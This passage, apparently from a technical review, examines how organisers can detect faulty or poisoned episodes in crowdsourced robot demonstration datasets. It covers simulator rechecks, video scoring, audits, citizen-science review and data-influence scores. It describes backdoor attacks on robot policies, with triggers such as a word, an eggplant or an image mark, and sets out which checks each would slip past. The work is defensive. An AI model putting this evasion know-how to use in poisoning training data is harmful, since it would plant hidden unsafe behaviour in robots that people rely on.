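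- **Keeping the same workers for longer** helps, because fewer newcomers take the opening quiz and the gold questions repeat less often. Experienced workers also tend to do better work.

Newly generated gold questions would be the best solution in principle, but they have to differ substantially from one another, because the group could recognise questions that varied only in small details.

### Rerunning the success check

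A demonstration often has a correct result, whatever path the arm takes. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that result to check demonstrations from the public. Contributors steer a simulated robot arm through a web page with a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. Each task has a *success checker*, a short program that tests conditions such as whether the cup is resting on the shelf. The dataset has 50,129 episodes of 207 tasks, and the team credits more than 70,000 contributors.

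That is less than one released episode per contributor, so testing each person with even ten gold questions would take more work than most of them supplied. AXIS tests the episodes instead. The success checker first runs in the contributor's browser, where it ends the attempt and packages the recording. The browser also uploads a note that the attempt succeeded, but the organiser's server does not rely on that note alone and can run the checker again. The server also rejects episodes with missing fields, invalid numbers, state and action records of different lengths, or physically implausible jumps between successive positions.

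By contrast, MolmoAct2 relied on the DROID collectors' own grades to select 74,604 successful episodes for training. A wrong grade would go unnoticed unless someone watched the video.

Rerunning the check after data cleaning matters even when every contributor is honest, because cleaning can damage good episodes. AXIS removes pauses, smooths the motion and converts it to 20 steps a second. In the AXIS test, all the raw episodes succeeded when replayed, but only 91.4% did after smoothing and 86.2% after the full process. An organiser who checked only the original uploads would miss these failures, which affected about one in seven episodes.

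Pretraining the VLA π0.5 on AXIS data raised its success rate on a set of altered simulated tasks from 83.9% to 88.8%. Pretraining it on the same number of episodes from another simulated dataset lowered the rate to 57.5%. The AXIS data is clearly useful, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy on unchecked episodes, so the result doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

The check has not been tested on poisoned episodes either. How it would perform depends on what the server replays. If the server restores the recorded positions of the robot and objects one after another, a pass shows that the cup ended up on the shelf but not that the recorded commands put it there. AXIS replays positions this way when it renders images for training, because the motion can drift from the original when commands are rerun in a simulator. To catch altered commands, the server would have to execute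 them and allow for some drift.

AXIS also limits contributors to supplying little beyond the robot's movement, which may be the more important protection. The organiser's software writes the instruction, arranges the scene and renders the training images. Contributors therefore can't add a trigger word, and they could add a trigger object only by tampering with the uploaded scene, which the server could compare with the one it assigned. They could still make the robot do something odd in a particular pose or arrangement of objects and then complete the task. These conclusions are inferred from AXIS's design and have not been tested.

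All of this requires a simulator that contains the whole scene. AXIS covers one type of arm at a simulated table, and an organiser can't rerun an episode from a contributor's kitchen without first building a simulated copy of the room.

### Scoring the video instead

Software can assess real recordings automatically from the video. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, used this approach to select the 1,222 community datasets on which they trained their model. They first removed datasets with missing fields or corrupt samples, recordings of policy tests, and data with unsuitable licences. Finally, they used TOPReward, a score that estimates whether a video shows the robot completing the instructed task.

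Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, explain how the score works. A vision-language model receives the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the written instruction, followed by a question about whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer "True":

$$r=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video},\text{instruction})$$

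A probability of 90% gives a score of −0.11, and 10% gives −2.30. The model needs no extra training on robot data.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the score rises as a robot makes progress. On 497 successful real-robot episodes, the rank correlation between the score and the order of the frames was 0.94 with one open model but only 0.62 with another. A score could also rise over time regardless of the instruction, so the team separately compared each video's score under the right instruction with its scores under wrong ones, and found that the instruction affected the score.

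MolmoAct2 averages the score over three sampled episodes from each dataset and admits the dataset if the result exceeds the average for a group of datasets that people had checked and found to be good. This threshold is strict, because some of the good datasets must fall below it unless they all score the same. The filter should work well against datasets full of failed attempts or meaningless instructions, although the paper does not report how much this step alone improved the policy.

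Three episodes are too few to find a rare problem. The admitted datasets contain about 31 episodes on average, so a random sample of three would include a single poisoned episode only about 10% of the time. If the sample did include the poisoned episode, averaging would not necessarily hide it, because logarithms give low probabilities a lot of weight. With raw scores, episodes rated 90%, 90% and 10% average to the equivalent of 43%. The organiser should pick the sample at random after the upload, so contributors cannot predict which episodes the judge will see.

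The score also ignores the recorded actions, so an episode can pass even if its commands don't match the motion in the video. The following table shows how each check would probably handle the poisoned episodes from published attacks if it examined every episode. These are predictions based on how the attacks and checks work, not test results.

| Poisoned episode | Execute the commands in a simulator and check the result | Score the video against the instruction |
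|---|---|---|
| Frozen scene and fixed pose (Bühler and Schutera) | Reject | Probably reject |
| Altered gripper commands (DropVLA) | Reject if the robot drops the object | Pass |
| Altered arm commands (State Backdoor) | Probably reject | Pass |
| A different task, properly performed (GoBA) | Reject, because the instructed task fails | Probably reject |
| Correct actions with a mark in the image (clean-label) | Pass | Pass |

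Checking whether a demonstration completes the task is more useful here than checking whether its movements are physically possible. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), researchers built poisoned demonstrations with altered movements that a robot could execute but that led to failure at the task. A test for sudden jumps would miss these demonstrations, but a reliable success check could reject them.

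### Calibration tasks for operators

AXIS and MolmoAct2 select episodes or datasets rather than testing operators before they contribute. The closest robot equivalent of a gold question would be a calibration task that every contributor attempts periodically. Space Warps, a citizen science project, does something similar by showing volunteers training images with known answers.

Such a task could help separate an operator's skill from the effects of their laboratory. If all contributors performed one task in the same simulator, differences in performance would come mostly from the operators. A physical version could test the equipment. For example, the operator could touch the robot's fingertip to several points at known positions, and software could calculate the fingertip's position from the recorded joint angles. A fixed error in a joint sensor would show up as a mismatch between the calculated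 and known positions.

The same binomial calculation applies to operators. Twenty attempts at 15 seconds each would take five minutes and could distinguish people who succeed 90% of the time from those who succeed 60%. Contributors might recognise a standard scene and take more care with it, but software like AXIS's task generator could vary the objects and their positions while keeping an automatic success check.

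A good result shows that the operator can perform the task, but not that they will upload honest episodes the next day.

### Auditing a random sample

An organiser without a reliable automatic check can have people watch a random sample of episodes. If $m$ of $N$ episodes are poisoned and reviewers watch $n$, the probability that the sample contains at least one is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

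Bühler and Schutera planted a backdoor with three poisoned episodes in a dataset of 323. The table shows how well an audit of that dataset would work, including when a reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned episodes they see.

| Episodes watched | Sample includes a poisoned episode | Reviewer finds one, if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 40% | 21% |
| 204 | 95% | 68% |
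| 323 | 100% | 88% |

A 95% chance of including at least one of the three poisoned episodes therefore requires watching 63% of the dataset. That percentage stays almost the same in larger pools if the number of poisoned episodes stays at three. For the 22,900 community episodes used for SmolVLA, it is about 14,500. If the attacker instead had to poison 1% of the pool, or about 230 episodes, watching 295 would be enough. The audit therefore has to be about 50 times larger if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share.

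Even the larger audit is feasible for a community pool, since watching 14,500 episodes at 15 seconds each takes about 60 hours. Finding one poisoned episode would also give the organiser a reason to inspect everything else from that contributor.

Recognizing a poisoned episode is the harder part. Bühler and Schutera's episodes are easy to spot, but the trigger in a real-robot example from *TMT* is an eggplant, which would not look suspicious next to a carrot. The instruction is to put the carrot in a pot, but when the eggplant is present, the robot picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the table. A reviewer would have to notice that the robot handled the wrong object and not mistake this for a labelling error. Altered commands would not be visible in the video.

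Programmatic gold, which creates test items by adding known errors to correct data, could measure how often reviewers miss tampering. The organiser would copy clean episodes, swap some of their instructions or shift some of their gripper commands, and hide the altered copies among the episodes for review. A reviewer who caught 15 of 20 would have an estimated detection rate of 75%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51 to 91%. The organiser would have to remove the altered copies before training. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of tampering the organiser had imitated.

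There is still no direct evidence on how well people detect poisoned episodes. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could detect, and how that number changes as datasets grow and become more varied.

### Testing the trained policy

Organisers can also test the trained policy on tasks with a known goal, rather than assessing contributors or episodes directly. This is the usual way to judge a dataset, and it reveals faults that no one noticed in the recordings. A developer could train one policy with a contributor's data and another without it, then compare their success rates, but doing this for every contributor is expensive.

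A backdoor can go undetected in this test. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned policies succeeded as often as the clean one on ordinary instructions. The team also compared the three policies' predicted joint angles with the recorded ones in 80 clean episodes held out of training, and all three scored about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger set of verified episodes would not have revealed the backdoor, because none of them contained the trigger word. When the instruction did contain it, the policy trained on three poisoned episodes scored 0.17.

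Researchers who study backdoors therefore count successes with and without the trigger separately, as in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. They can do this because they chose the trigger. An organiser would have to guess it, and it could be any of countless words, objects, marks or poses.

Some triggers might appear in testing by chance. If 1% of test scenes contained an eggplant, 200 rollouts would have an 87% chance of including at least one such scene. But a policy that normally succeeds 90% of the time would also fail about 20 of those rollouts for ordinary reasons, so one more failure, such as a dropped carrot, would attract little attention. A robot that reached for a knife instead would be much easier to notice if someone watched the rollouts rather than just counting successes.

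## Automatic filters and expert review in citizen science

Citizen-science projects receive far more records than experts can check, so they use volunteers and automatic rules to choose which ones an expert sees. Space Warps does this for images of gravitational lenses, eBird for bird sightings and iNaturalist for wildlife of all kinds. Robot developers already filter recordings in similar ways. Their filters work well against broken data, but they also discard some valuable episodes and would rarely flag a poisoned episode in which the robot moves normally.

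### Space Warps: more reviews for doubtful images

A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy, often into an arc or ring. Lenses are rare, and Space Warps volunteers search for them by marking telescope images as "lens" or "not a lens". The organisers mix in training images with known answers and immediately tell volunteers whether they marked them correctly. *Space Warps* (2015) describes the first search, in which training images made up 40% of what a new volunteer saw. This share fell as volunteers gained experience, but never below 10%, to keep them alert.

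From the training images, software estimates two rates for each volunteer. The hit rate $h$ is how often they recognise a lens, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is how often they call something else a lens. They play the same role as the entries in a Dawid–Skene error table, but they come from known answers rather than from agreement. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, give the current formulas:

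$$h=\frac{1+\text{lenses recognised}}{2+\text{lenses shown}},\qquad f=\frac{1+\text{non-lenses called lenses}}{2+\text{non-lenses shown}}$$

A new volunteer starts with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so their answers have no effect. Someone who has recognised 17 of 18 lenses and misjudged 1 of 18 non-lenses has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

Every image starts with a probability $p$ of 0.0005 of being a lens. When a volunteer answers "lens", Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

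$$p'=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

For a "not a lens" answer, $1-h$ and $1-f$ replace $h$ and $f$. If every volunteer has the rates in the example, each "lens" answer multiplies the odds by nine and each "not a lens" answer divides them by nine.

| "Lens" answers in a row | Probability of a lens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 97% |

The software retires an image after 25 answers, or sooner if its probability falls below 0.001% and at least six volunteers have seen it. Images above 1% go to a second stage, where volunteers grade them from "definite" to "non-lens", and the highest-graded images go to researchers. A few images with extremely high scores skip the second stage.

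In 2026 Holloway and colleagues used this system on images from the Euclid space telescope. Neural networks first scored 68 million objects, volunteers then looked at 300,000, and researchers inspected just over 30,000. The search produced 15,000 good candidates. The main part of the search found an estimated 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable lenses combined. The team estimated the losses by sending random samples to the next stage whatever their score, including 50,000 objects shown to volunteers. More candidates failed at the last threshold before expert review than at any other stage. The team had set that threshold according to how many images the researchers had time to inspect.

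In the first search, a system that weighted volunteers by their measured rates recovered about 90% of the simulated lenses, while a vote that counted everyone equally never reached 80%. But the organisers had chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see. *Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (2020) reports that volunteers in a 2018 search recognised 90% of the easy simulated lenses and only a third of the hard ones. A hit rate measured on easy examples can therefore greatly overstate how well volunteers detect hard ones.

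Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, calculated that one researcher's answer was worth 1.9 volunteers' answers for rejecting obvious non-lenses. They could have removed 70% of the non-lenses before expert review and lost only 1.5% of the good candidates.

Robot datasets can similarly use an *adaptive number of reviews*. Suppose 5% of episodes are faulty and reviewers have the same rates as in the example. One approval lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 0.6%, so the organiser could stop there. One rejection raises it to 32%, so the episode needs more reviews. About 86% of episodes would need only one review, so this method would take far fewer reviews than giving every episode three.

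Stopping early also helps an attacker. If a tenth of reviewers were malicious, they could approve about 10% of the poisoned episodes on their own, compared with 2.8% under a majority vote of three. Requiring a minimum number of reviews, such as the six Space Warps needs before retiring an image early, would reduce this risk but also eliminate most of the savings. No one has tested this trade-off on poisoned robot data.

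### eBird: expected ranges and local reviewers

eBird is a worldwide database of bird sightings. Volunteers with local knowledge set a filter for each region, which lists the highest count they expect of each species at each time of year. eBird gives the example of Lubbock County in Texas, where the filter flags a report of more than 50 horned larks in June, or of even one common raven at any time. A flagged sighting stays out of public view until a regional reviewer has considered the observer's notes, photographs or recordings. If the evidence is too weak, the sighting remains visible only to the people who reported it.

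In 2017 eBird's filters flagged about 4.1 million records, or 4.6% of the total, as outside the expected range, and reviewers accepted 57% of them. That 57% is the share of flags that were false alarms. It does not measure eBird's overall accuracy, because it leaves out errors in the 95.4% of records that the filters did not flag.

According to *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, expert reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours on almost 23 million records by 2018, or about 30 seconds on each. Finer filters could reduce this work. Virginia's wildlife agency, the DWR, describes a volunteer's plan to split the state's 20 or so regional filters into smaller ones. Filtering by elevation as well would prevent many false flags in the Blue Ridge Mountains, where different birds live at different elevations.

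For robots, the equivalent of a regional filter is an expected range for each robot and task. An organiser could set limits on how long a particular arm takes to put a cup on a shelf, how fast its joints move and how often its gripper opens. The equivalent of a regional reviewer is someone who knows the hardware. That person might recognise overshooting as a symptom of delayed controls, whereas a general reviewer would blame the operator.

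eBird also reruns older records whenever volunteers update a filter. A robot dataset could do the same after researchers publish a new attack, provided the organiser keeps the original recordings. But hiding a bird record is easier than removing its robot equivalent, because any policy already trained on the episode may have learned from it.

### iNaturalist: agreement between volunteers

On iNaturalist, people upload a photograph or sound recording of an organism and other users suggest what it is. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues explain in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that a record usually becomes "Research Grade" when it has a date, a location and at least two identifications, with more than two-thirds agreeing on the species. Anyone can identify records, and experts' identifications carry no extra weight.

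Despite this simple rule, Research Grade records are usually right. In February 2024, iNaturalist (2024) estimated that 97% of them were correct, compared with 79% of records that still needed identification. The estimate in iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) was 95%. For a 2025 experiment, Callaghan and colleagues report that 1% were wrong and 8% uncertain. In an independent test that Botany One describes, 50 experts checked plant records from Western Australia and found 97% of the Research Grade ones correct. Of the errors, 83% were in the right genus.

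These averages are less informative about rare species, because iNaturalist still had too few of them to estimate accuracy after four experiments covering 12,464 Research Grade records. The people checking the records could also see the earlier identifications, so they may have repeated some of the mistakes.

The two-thirds rule gives some protection against fake accounts. Two accounts are enough to promote a record that nobody else looks at. If one honest person disagrees, only two of the three identifications match, which is too few, and the attacker needs a third account. Each further honest objection requires two more. If $k$ honest people object, the attacker therefore needs at least

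$$2k+1$$

accounts, or $k+1$ under a simple majority. For episode reviews, this rule would be useful only if honest reviewers had a reason to object.

The way iNaturalist chose people for its accuracy tests may transfer to robot datasets better than the grading rule. In the May 2024 test, it looked for users who had improved at least three identifications of the same kind of organism, in the same country where possible. An organiser could similarly send episodes to people who have correctly reviewed recordings from the same robot.

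### Fake records

Some people deliberately falsify records on these platforms. The Kashmir Monitor reports that a birder from Kashmir used forged media to support sightings of Pallas's rosefinch. eBird hid all of the birder's past and future contributions from public view, and iNaturalist suspended the birder's account. A guide on iNaturalist describes a simpler method, which is to take a picture from the internet and invent a date and place for it. According to the guide, the most common culprits are probably students whose teachers require them to submit observations.

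AI tools have made convincing fakes easier to produce, sometimes by accident. The Next Web describes a photograph from Brazil that seemed to show a North American bird species never before seen in that area. The photographer had asked an AI tool to improve the picture, and it had added features of a different bird. The original showed an epaulet oriole, which is common there. Particle reports that AI-generated images of mantises have appeared on iNaturalist. eBird now lists artificially generated evidence as a form of data falsification.

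The rosefinch record and the Brazilian one both seemed remarkable, so people had good reason to examine them closely. A fake photograph of a sparrow in a town where sparrows are common would raise no flag, and few people would question it. We therefore learn more from the known cases about fakes that attract attention than about how many fakes get through. A poisoned robot episode is more like the fake sparrow, because the attacker gains nothing from making it look special.

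### Filters in robot data pipelines

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, describe a robot version of range filters and human review. To train LingBot-VLA 2.0, a VLA for 20 kinds of robot, they collected about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept 50,000. They began by measuring how smoothly each robot moved. One measure is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes:

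$$j_t=x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a recorded position or command at step $t$. Jerk is zero when acceleration is constant and large when the signal suddenly jumps. The team also calculated how many standard deviations each velocity and acceleration was from the average. They discarded an episode if any of these measures crossed a limit set separately for each type of robot. They also discarded an episode if the robot was almost still for more than 95% of it.

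People then compared the recorded states with the video. Software drew a model of the robot over the camera image, posed according to its joint readings, and they looked for places where the drawn robot and the real one didn't line up. This check should reveal a joint sensor with the wrong zero point if the error is large enough to see. It would probably miss the DropVLA and State Backdoor attacks, which alter the commands, because the joint readings still match the video if the attacker leaves them alone.

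*Green-VLA* (2026), from the Sber Robotics Center, shows why each robot needs its own limits. It reports a "tremble" score, which compares a robot's speed with a smoothed version of that speed. The average was 0.137 for DROID and about 0.40 for four other datasets in its mix. A single limit of 0.3 would accept the average DROID episode and reject the average episode from those four, even though the difference may come from the equipment or how it recorded data.

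In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered recordings by their instructions instead of their motion. They were training a model to estimate how long a robot still needs to finish a task, so each recording needed a meaningful goal. They removed recordings whose instructions were placeholders such as "undefined", notes such as "skip frame", or commands that involved only driving or walking, such as "move to the table". This left 83% of the recordings and 99% of the distinct instructions. In the Open X-Embodiment data, they removed about 268,000 recordings but only 200 distinct instructions, so most of the removed recordings shared a few useless labels.

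The high share of surviving instructions is good evidence that the filter kept rare tasks, but it does not measure whether unusual ways of performing a task survived. Preserving rare instructions may also weaken security, because an attacker could have written one of them. An invented trigger word would fail where the team accepted only instructions from a fixed list, but an ordinary word in a sensible sentence could pass. This security risk is an inference, since the team did not design the filter to catch poisoning.

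The RynnValue team also used the finished model to remove low-quality parts of demonstrations. The average success rate on several real-robot tasks rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, which supports filtering as a defence against ordinary noise.

### Good episodes that filters discard

An overly strict limit can discard a large share of good data. Suppose a good episode has 250 steps and each step's speed independently follows a normal distribution. The chance that at least one step is more than three standard deviations from the average is

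$$1-(1-0.0027)^{250}\approx 49\%$$

A filter with that limit would discard about half of the good episodes, while a limit of five standard deviations would discard almost none. Real speeds are neither independent nor normally distributed, so an organiser would have to measure the actual false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues describe their filters without giving this rate.

Automatic filters are especially likely to wrongly reject episodes in which the operator recovers from a mistake. Green-VLA's filters include a check that the gripper goes from open to closed to open again during a pick-and-place task. If the cup slips and the operator picks it up a second time, the pattern becomes open, closed, open, closed, open. A strict version of the check would reject this episode, although it could teach a policy what to do after dropping something. An attacker could create the same pattern by changing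 a short stretch of the recorded gripper commands from when the robot was carrying the cup. A person watching the video could tell the two apart, because the gripper opens mid-task only in the real recovery.

This is a good reason to send flagged episodes to a reviewer, as eBird does, instead of discarding them automatically. If reviewing them all is impractical, the organiser can estimate the loss by reviewing a random sample of discarded episodes. If 30 out of 200 turned out to be useful, the organiser could estimate that about 15% of all discarded episodes were useful, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 21%. Astronomers found such a loss in a similar way. An early Euclid search used a catalogue cut that removed some relatively nearby lenses, and the team dropped the cut for the 2026 search after a follow-up study found the problem.

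A filter can also make its own mistakes permanent. If an organiser calculates the normal range from accepted episodes and discards everything outside it, the filter will keep rejecting a new, better technique that falls outside the range, because the rejected episodes never count towards it.

### Poisoned episodes that look ordinary

A motion filter should catch a poisoned episode if the planted actions are jerky, physically implausible or almost motionless. Bühler and Schutera's episodes, with their frozen scene and fixed pose, would fail the LingBot-VLA check for stillness. But the GoBA episodes consist of ordinary grasps, so their jerk, speed and length could fall within the expected range. The trigger is a box in the scene, and a filter that measures only movement would not detect it.

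The filter could also compare images, but unfamiliar objects are normal in a pooled dataset, so a range narrow enough to flag a strange box would flag a lot of valuable data too.

A trained reviewer is more likely to detect poisoning if the same oddity recurs. One episode in which a robot ignores its instruction and moves a box looks like a labelling mistake, but five from the same contributor, all with the same box, look more like a pattern. The reviewer would have to notice that the robot behaves differently when the object is present, because a repeated object alone isn't suspicious. An honest contributor's kettle may appear in every recording from their kitchen.

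Repeated objects and phrases in poisoned episodes would be easier to spot if one person reviewed everything from a contributor, although a second reviewer should check a sample in case the first is dishonest. If an organiser instead randomly assigns a contributor's three poisoned episodes among 50 reviewers, one reviewer per episode, the chance that anyone sees more than one of them is about 6%. Grouping episodes by contributor would help less against DropVLA, which needed only one or two poisoned episodes.

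Even a good reviewer's flags would mostly be false alarms because poisoned episodes are so rare. Suppose 3 of 22,900 episodes are poisoned, and a reviewer flags 90% of poisoned episodes and 1% of clean ones. The reviewer would flag about 229 clean episodes and fewer than three poisoned ones, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct. If a second reviewer with the same rates independently checked the flagged episodes, about two clean and two poisoned ones would remain, which an expert could easily investigate. Space Warps uses stages for the same reason. But the 90% is an assumption, and the Space Warps volunteers' results on hard lenses suggest that the rate for a well-hidden trigger could be much lower.

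## Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot

A recording's appearance can be a poor guide to its value for training. DROID's collectors followed a careful protocol, but OpenVLA's developers gave the dataset much less weight because it hurt performance, as Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. Robotics researchers have therefore developed scores that estimate how much each episode helps or harms the trained policy. These scores work well on clumsy and faulty demonstrations. There appears to be no published test of them on a planted robot backdoor, and scores based on ordinary rollouts are unlikely to detect one.

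### Scores that need only the dataset

Hejna and colleagues' method, DemInf, looks for episodes in which the action is predictable from the situation. It measures the *mutual information* between situations $S$ and actions $A$, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the dataset contains varied actions, and the second is small when operators act alike in similar situations. Without the first term, a robot that always did the same thing would get a perfect score.

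To score a single step, DemInf compresses the situation and the action into short lists of numbers. It then finds the distance to the step's $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting a neighbour as near only if both its situation and its action are similar. Finally, it counts how many steps fall within that distance on situation alone ($n_s$) and on action alone ($n_a$):

$$\text{score}\propto-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$$

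The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. With $k = 5$, if only six steps have a similar situation, nearly everyone in that situation did the same thing. If 100 steps do, the action was unusual for a common situation, and the score is 2.7 points lower. An episode's score is the average of its steps' scores.

If the pool also contained better demonstrations for comparison, DemInf should detect the fault in Maniformer's first block-picking protocol, where operators reached left or right for reasons the cameras didn't record. On Robomimic's can-moving task, filtering with DemInf improved success by over 10% compared with training on everything. On two real-robot tasks in which half of the demonstrations were deliberately poor, training on the half that DemInf kept worked better than training on a random half, but on the harder task, training on the full dataset worked slightly better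 still.

Behaviour can be predictable without being useful. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DemInf can favour long pauses, because a motionless robot is very predictable. DemInf might therefore give a good score to Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, in which the arm holds one position.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) score progress instead in *SCIZOR*. Their model looks at two images from an episode and estimates how much time separates them. If $T$ seconds really passed and the model estimates $T_p$, the stretch between the images gets a penalty of

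$$V=T-T_p$$

SCIZOR gives a penalty of 1.5 to two seconds of fumbling that look like half a second of normal progress. A second component removes stretches whose video and actions are nearly identical to others in the dataset. Because SCIZOR removes short stretches rather than whole episodes, it can drop a failed grasp and keep the recovery that follows.

SCIZOR raised average success by 5.4 percentage points on Robomimic, 8.1 on a policy trained on Open X-Embodiment data, and 32.9 on real robots trained on a mix of autonomous runs and human corrections. The real-robot dataset had the smallest share of data removed, 7.9%, compared with 29.6% for Robomimic. The method assumes that most of the data is good and that tasks progress steadily, so it may misclassify stirring a pot as getting stuck.

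SCIZOR would probably remove Bühler and Schutera's frozen episodes, and its search for duplicates should limit an attacker who uploads the same episode many times. But the progress model takes only images as input, so altered commands don't affect its estimate. A GoBA episode should also pass this check, because the robot makes steady progress on the wrong task.

### Scores based on the robot's successes and failures

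A demonstration can succeed and still teach a bad habit. A person may pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl without trouble, while a robot that imitates this grasp keeps dropping it. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) present Demo-SCORE, which finds such demonstrations in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several stages of training and record which rollouts succeed.
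3. Train small classifiers to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether a rollout succeeded. Choose the one that works best on rollouts from the last stage.
4. Apply that classifier to every step of each demonstration, and discard demonstrations whose average predicted success is below the average for the rollouts used in training.

Demo-SCORE tests its classifier on a different stage of training because the classifier could otherwise learn quirks of one version of the policy. In a simulated peg task, the final policy succeeded 94.4% of the time with this test and 88.5% without it, compared with 79.9% for a policy trained on all the data. On four real-robot tasks, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points on average.

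Demo-SCORE discards demonstrations that resemble failures, but resemblance doesn't show that a demonstration caused the failures. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's effect more directly with *influence functions*, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The alternative is to retrain the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation, according to *TUCO* (2026), a newer method for selecting simulated demonstrations.

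CUPID starts by comparing each step $(s,a)$ of a demonstration with each step $(s',a')$ of a rollout:

$$\phi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,B^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

The first gradient is the change in the policy's parameters that would make the robot's action in the rollout more likely. The second is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated step. The matrix $B$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The result is positive if giving the demonstrated step more weight would make the robot's action more likely, and negative if less likely.

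The demonstration's score then combines these comparisons over $m$ rollouts:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\phi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the demonstration, $\tau_i$ is a rollout, $T$ is the rollout's length, and $R$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose a demonstration's influence, divided by rollout length, is 2 for each of three failed rollouts and 1 for each of two successful ones. Its score is (1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2)/5, or −0.8, so it is a candidate for removal. For policies that generate actions by removing noise, action probabilities are hard to calculate, so the team uses gradients of the squared size of the predicted noise for both the rollout and the demonstration.

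One experiment shows how this differs from judging quality by appearance. A robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, and the dataset contained 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up first. Sliding looked smoother, but the team changed the weight distribution inside the box for the test, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. Training on the data CUPID selected raised the success rate to 84–88%. DemInf scored the sliding demonstrations higher because they varied less, and Demo-SCORE couldn't work because there were no successful rollouts to train it on.

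Removing data doesn't always help. On Robomimic's Transport task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations, selected by CUPID's method with an added quality score, outperformed a much larger published policy. But on Square, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

### Scores based on agreement with verified episodes

An organiser with a small reference set can use it instead of rollouts. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quality over Quantity*, published in March. They calculate the gradient $g$ for each demonstrated step, scale it to length 1, and compare it with the gradients for all the steps in the reference set $V$:

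$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\ g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

A high score means that training on the step would change the policy much as training on at least one verified step would. Taking the maximum over the verified steps avoids scoring a grasp by its similarity to a reaching movement. The method averages the scores over each episode and keeps the highest-scoring episodes.

In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, policies trained on the selected episodes succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. These tests were fairly favourable to the method because it kept exactly as many episodes as there were successful demonstrations, a number an organiser may not know. A reliable success check could also have removed the failed demonstrations directly.

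*RoboDrop*, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) published in September, makes the comparison more specific. For each step, it finds the ten verified steps that look most similar among those with a similar instruction, and takes a weighted average of their gradients. The step's score is the cosine of the angle between its own gradient and that average:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\langle g,\bar g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\bar g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

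A score of 1 means both gradients point the same way, and a negative score means they conflict. RoboDrop calculates the scores during one practice pass through the data, averages them by episode and discards the practice policy. The developer then trains a new policy on the reference set and the remaining episodes.

The team tested RoboDrop on four real tasks, such as hanging a cup on a rack and putting tape in a drawer. Each task had 100 episodes, 20 of them from non-experts. Ten expert episodes served as the reference set, and RoboDrop removed 20% of the other 90. The team ran each resulting policy 20 times per task.

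| Method used to remove 20% of episodes | Successful rollouts out of 80 | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 28 | 35.00% |
| SCIZOR | 36 | 45.00% |
| Quality over Quantity | 37 | 46.25% |
| Similarity to verified episodes | 47 | 58.75% |
| RoboDrop | 51 | 63.75% |

RoboDrop's gain of almost 29 points over the unfiltered data is too large to plausibly be chance (the 95% interval is about 14 to 44 points). Its lead over the similarity method is only four rollouts, so the two could easily swap places in another test. The comparison may also understate SCIZOR's performance, since SCIZOR normally removes parts of episodes. The 20% cut was close to the true share of non-expert episodes (22%). When RoboDrop removed only 10%, the success rate was 50%. A version that chose the number of episodes to remove automatically reached 67.5%.

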